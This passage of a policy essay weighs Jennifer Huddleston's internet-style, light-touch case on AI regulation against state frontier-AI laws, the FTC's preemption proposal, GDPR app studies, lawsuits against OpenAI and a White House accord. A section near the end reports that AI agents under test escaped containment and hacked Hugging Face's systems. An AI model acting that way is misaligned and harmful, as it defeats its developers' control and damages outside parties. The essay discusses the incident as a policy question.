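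Her response to the signed order was warmer. She called it "a positive step" because it recognised the danger of a patchwork, but repeated that a later president could revoke it and that its instructions to the FTC concerned her. She did not repeat her complaint about broadband money. She was harder on Biden's order, and part of the difference is easy to justify, since Biden placed new duties on private companies while Trump mostly told federal officials what to do. But threatening to withhold broadband money that Congress approved raises much the same question about who makes the law.

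An order that can be revoked may still have lasting effects. Ko and Stroud argue that the administration discourages state laws without formally displacing them. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on AI safety and transparency won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. The Arizona disclosure proposal also lost momentum after the December order. Bills fail for many reasons, and Ko and Stroud say only that the order may partly explain what happened in Arizona. That would be an odd result for a policy aimed at onerous regulation, because the proposal was a narrow measure against deception.

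In March 2026 the White House followed the order with a legislative framework that would leave states their traditional powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety. That month Huddleston discussed government control of AI on the Cato Institute podcast *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026), which covered the federal government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a New York proposal to police chatbot advice, and the public fears that make restrictive policies more attractive.

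The FTC published its proposal in July 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the FTC reasons that a state ban on algorithmic discrimination could push a developer to distort accurate outputs so that different groups get similar results. If the developer still advertised the system as accurate, it would be deceiving customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC concludes that federal law overrides a state law that creates this conflict, and gives Colorado's AI law as its example.

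In a public comment, Huddleston and two Cato colleagues agreed that the proposal had identified real free-speech problems in state laws (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño 2026). But they urged the agency to show restraint about its own authority and consider how its actions might affect innovation and expression.

Groups with different politics reached a similar view of the agency's role. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that accuracy makes sense for a medical classifier, whose answers doctors can check, but not for the overall behaviour of a chatbot. Developers have to choose how a chatbot answers, and there is no neutral version to return to. The groups also warned that a future commission could use the same power over what a model says about climate science or vaccines. This closely resembles Huddleston's 2024 warning to people who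 liked Biden's order. Unlike the Cato writers, the groups have long supported more regulation of technology companies, so their agreement is some evidence that the objection does not depend on a libertarian view of markets.

### State law at the end of 2026

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, and three large states have now passed similar laws for the most powerful models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main requirements of these laws.

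| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

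Huddleston does not appear to have published a comment on any of these three laws. Her objection to state rules on models would apply to all of them, but the claim that such rules produce a costly patchwork looks weaker than it did in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's law had become so similar to California's that developers did not yet face the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. The two laws' reporting deadlines are 15 days and 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both.

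Huddleston's concern about states governing people outside their borders still applies when state rules converge. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Three state legislatures may therefore end up writing the national rule, the outcome Huddleston objected to when she said such decisions should not belong to "California or Texas". Engine, a group that represents startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules designed for the largest models also affect the startups that build products on them.

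Colorado has moved partway toward what Huddleston wanted. In May 2026 it replaced its delayed 2024 law with SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), the new version focuses less on the technology and more on its results. It still requires companies to make disclosures, and gives consumers rights, when automated systems help make decisions about people.

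Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended, even as the state's attorney general prepared a hearing on detailed rules. A company planning for January has to follow a statute, draft rules and a lawsuit. This is a fair example of the uncertainty Huddleston complains about, although the federal government has contributed to it.

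The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that answers several objections to the moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would displace state laws for three years, the same length as the first internet tax ban, and set a federal standard that includes an independent assessment of the most powerful models. That assessment is heavier regulation than Huddleston usually favours, but it would come from Congress rather than the states. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the draft targets certain state laws on AI development and would leave many existing state laws in place. The Ohio firm would probably still have to help its customers comply with New York City's audit requirement and any Colorado rules that survive.

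## Where critics disagree, and the evidence

Huddleston's case for treating AI like the early internet assumes that light regulation helped the internet succeed. Nobody disputes that American internet companies succeeded. Thierer counts 18 American companies among the world's 25 largest digital companies, which is consistent with other measures. The federal Bureau of Economic Analysis put the digital economy at about a tenth of American GDP in 2022. Bradford (2024) reports in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that American companies had 73 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, while European companies had less than 4 percent.

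Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disagrees with the many people in Washington who think regulation explains this gap. Vice President JD Vance told the European Union in early 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, which Bradford discusses, the legal scholar Anupam Chander argues more carefully that American start-ups benefited from low liability for their users' posts and from weak privacy law, while European ones struggled with strict privacy rules.

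The liability half of Chander's argument is persuasive. A website with ten employees cannot read a million posts a day, and a single defamation suit could bankrupt it. Section 230 removed most of that risk.

Bradford attributes Europe's lag to four other causes. Europe's digital market is still split along national lines, so a start-up in Lisbon cannot expand across the continent as easily as one in Denver can expand across the United States. European capital markets are less developed, which matters to companies that lose money for years before making a profit. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage risk-taking, and Europe has done less to attract skilled immigrants.

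Public research is another rival explanation for America's lead in web companies, though a weaker one. The Defense Department funded the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, decades before the Clinton administration had an internet policy. But Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a publicly funded European laboratory, and the largest web companies still developed in America.

The timing partly supports Bradford's argument. Europe's best-known digital rules took effect in 2018 or later, when Amazon and Google were already enormous. But the EU had adopted an earlier privacy directive in 1995, so timing alone does not show that European regulation was harmless. China is no easier to interpret. Its internet companies also grew large under light regulation, as Bradford acknowledges, but the government kept out some of their strongest American rivals.

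Two of Bradford's four causes of Europe's lag are legal, since differing national rules are part of what splits the market and bankruptcy law is a kind of regulation. Her account therefore supports Huddleston's worry about differing state laws, even though it undermines the claim that strict rules caused the lag. A country could avoid Europe's main problems by adopting one strict national law.

Regulation has also sometimes helped an industry. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, give the example of GSM, a mobile phone standard that the EU made mandatory while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson had worked closely on GSM, and in the 1990s they became world leaders in network equipment. But Meyers and de Streel also find that European privacy law failed to produce the thriving privacy-technology industry that legislators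 wanted. They conclude that the effect of regulation depends on its design and warn that very prescriptive rules are especially risky in digital markets, where new entrants do much of the innovating. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters.

### What happened to apps under Europe's privacy law

Comparisons between whole economies cannot isolate the effect of regulation because too much else differs. Economists can learn more from a single rule with a known starting date. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful case because it is broad and applies from an app's first day. Developers have to protect personal data by design and honour users' requests to see or erase it. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

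Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Every quarter they recorded which apps were available and roughly how many people had installed them. New apps often took months to appear in the data, which could have understated the number of new apps in the last few quarters. To avoid this, they compared groups of apps observed for the same length of time after launch.

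About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared had only about 3 percent of total usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps was more serious, because the number that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40 percent, which means the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how readily people switch between apps to estimate that the long-run loss was about 32 percent of the benefit consumers got from apps.

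This is good evidence for Huddleston's claim that nobody can predict a technology's best uses. If developers had known which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the failures. But the 32 percent figure excludes the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 percent, and some of that decline continued an earlier trend.

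The study also has a serious weakness. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of the apps. It had started clearing out old and low-quality ones, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly.

Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues attribute the losses outside the EU to the law's reach, since it covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

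The finding about new apps is more robust, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up could not have affected. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But the number of new apps had begun to fall before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, though perhaps by much less than 47 percent.

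In AI, the result applies most directly to small firms such as the Ohio company with the hiring software. When one person can build a product in a few weeks, a modest compliance cost may exceed everything the product would earn. A company that spends billions on a model is unlikely to abandon it over the cost of an audit. The app study therefore supports Huddleston's opposition to rules on all AI products, but it is weak evidence against rules that cover only the largest developers.

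### Lawsuits after the harm

Regulation may be justified where lawsuits work badly. The economist Steven Shavell explained when to expect this in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, which is close to Thierer and Castillo's argument that regulators know too little. It works less well when victims are unlikely to sue, or when the harm could exceed what the company could pay. A company worth $10 million has the same financial reason to avoid a $50 million accident as a $5 billion accident, because either would bankrupt it.

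Lawsuits against OpenAI are now a large test of this approach. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits are also under way. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

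Huddleston can reasonably cite these suits as evidence that states can act against an AI company without waiting for a new federal AI agency. Consumer protection law already forbids companies in any industry to mislead customers about safety. The states may also obtain internal documents that a regulator would not have known to ask for. If the states win, other chatbot companies will have a strong reason to change their products.

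But ChatGPT had been public for almost four years when the eight states sued. If their allegations are true, some people suffered harm that no payment can undo. Suicide usually has several causes, so it may also be hard to prove what role a chatbot played. A company that expects many claims to fail for lack of proof has less reason to prevent the harm.

Prior approval might not have done much better. A chatbot might encourage a delusion only after weeks of conversation with a vulnerable person, and a short test before release could easily miss that. Critics have a better case for requiring companies to monitor for and report such incidents, because regulators could then respond before the lawsuits end.

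Extending Section 230 to AI, as Thierer wants, would make matters worse. If Congress treated a chatbot's answers like posts by a website's users, OpenAI could probably defeat many claims based on what ChatGPT told people. Anyone who opposes prior approval because they think lawsuits deter harm has a good reason to keep those lawsuits available.

### A voluntary accord

Soft law, such as voluntary commitments, might prevent some harms without a licensing system. Companies made voluntary commitments on AI in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

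Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

Speed is the best argument for the accord. Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. If the six companies keep their word, they will have auditors more than a year earlier. Officials can also change a voluntary standard quickly if the first version is useless.

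A company could hire a lenient auditor or ignore a critical one, and because the commitments are voluntary, it might suffer nothing worse than bad publicity. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if the promise was specific enough to show that the company broke it. The accord will be more convincing if auditors can examine the models themselves and publish their findings, and more convincing still if a company delays a release because of an audit.

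Huddleston's earlier work on soft law suggests a different concern. If the White House settles the standards privately with six large companies, customers may later expect smaller developers to meet rules that those developers had no part in writing. She made a similar complaint about the first federal guidance on driverless cars.

### Whether the internet analogy covers severe risks

Lawsuits and voluntary standards depend on people being able to learn from a harm and do better next time. People could usually do this with the early internet, but critics doubt they will be able to with the most dangerous AI systems.

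Their concern became more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tiwari (2026), in *Can AI Be Governed?*, describes swarms of agents coordinating the attack. Senator Bernie Sanders responded with a letter calling on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI development. Londoño (2026), one of Huddleston's Cato colleagues, discusses the letter. An "AI Kill Switch Act" had also been proposed by early September, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

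The incident does not fit Huddleston's comparison of AI to a hammer, because nobody set out to misuse the tool. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who intentionally break into computers. Hugging Face might still be able to sue for negligence, but that would depend on what precautions a court thought reasonable for a very new kind of test.

The incident doesn't strongly support requiring a licence before release either, since the agents did the damage during testing. A rule that prevented it would have to govern how companies run their own experiments, for instance by requiring them to isolate dangerous tests from the internet. In Huddleston's favour, the damage was recoverable, and OpenAI published an account of the incident that other developers could use to improve their own precautions.

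The argument became more heated in September. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. This was a personal estimate, and no record of past cases exists from which to calculate it.

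In the summary line of *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (September 14), Huddleston writes that we have "found better solutions to the concerns that balance the risks", while letting technology progress "without shutting down innovation". This is a reasonable answer to somebody who wants to halt AI development. It is less effective against a proposal to make companies isolate their tests, which would let innovation continue at some extra cost.

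Other people who doubt the extinction warnings disagree about what follows from that doubt. Franzen worries more about humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans, which is close to Huddleston's emphasis on bad actors. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, considers the chief executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection and criticises them for describing an existential threat as if somebody else should prevent it. A person can share this scepticism and still want stricter rules for the companies.

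The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case for treating AI like the internet or electricity. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into applications, and getting people to adopt them. Because these happen at different speeds, the essay predicts that the largest economic and social effects will take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and schools to change slowly, but it is less reassuring about an experimental system that can break into another company's computers before anyone has adopted the system.

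Calling AI a normal technology does not settle how much to regulate it. Alexander Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed by Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, wants governments to regulate AI like any other technology and not passively accept it as inevitable. Passenger aircraft and medicines are normal technologies too, and both need government approval before they go on sale. Huddleston's argument depends on AI resembling the internet in particular, and some uses of AI resemble it much more than others.

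### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a new use of AI would bring a benefit of 10 but has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, five times the benefit, so a legislator who weighed one against the other would restrict the use. Huddleston's 2023 test is whether catastrophic or irreversible harm is "certain or highly likely", so a legislator who applied it would allow the use, because the loss is unlikely. Even a 10 percent chance of disaster, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate, would hardly count as highly likely.

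Huddleston's defenders can reasonably reply that if legislators accept any proposed probability, they can justify banning anything. Suppose a critic imagines a one-in-a-million chance that the same AI will cause a loss of 100 million. The expected loss is 100, ten times the benefit, although the critic has no evidence for either number. Supporters of the technology could just as easily imagine a one-in-a-million chance that it will prevent a loss of that size. The calculation then gives no useful answer, because its result depends on who imagines the largest disaster.

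Requiring harm to be highly likely prevents this, but it also excludes risks for which there is decent evidence. In the first example, the benefit equals the expected loss when the chance of disaster is 0.2 percent. Legislators could therefore ask for evidence that the risk is above that level, such as failures in realistic tests or smaller accidents of the same kind. An accident like the one at Hugging Face would be relevant, although it would not by itself show how likely a much larger accident is.

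Legislators also have options short of a ban. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance of disaster. With a 1 percent risk, it reduces the expected loss from 50 to 25, well worth the cost. It is worthwhile whenever the original risk is above 0.04 percent, a fifth of the level that would justify a ban. LawAI makes a related point in describing *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. Winter and Bullock accept that some safety measures hold back innovation and that some deregulation is dangerous, but they do not think every policy involves that trade-off. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 0.1 percent can both support a safeguard if it is cheap enough.
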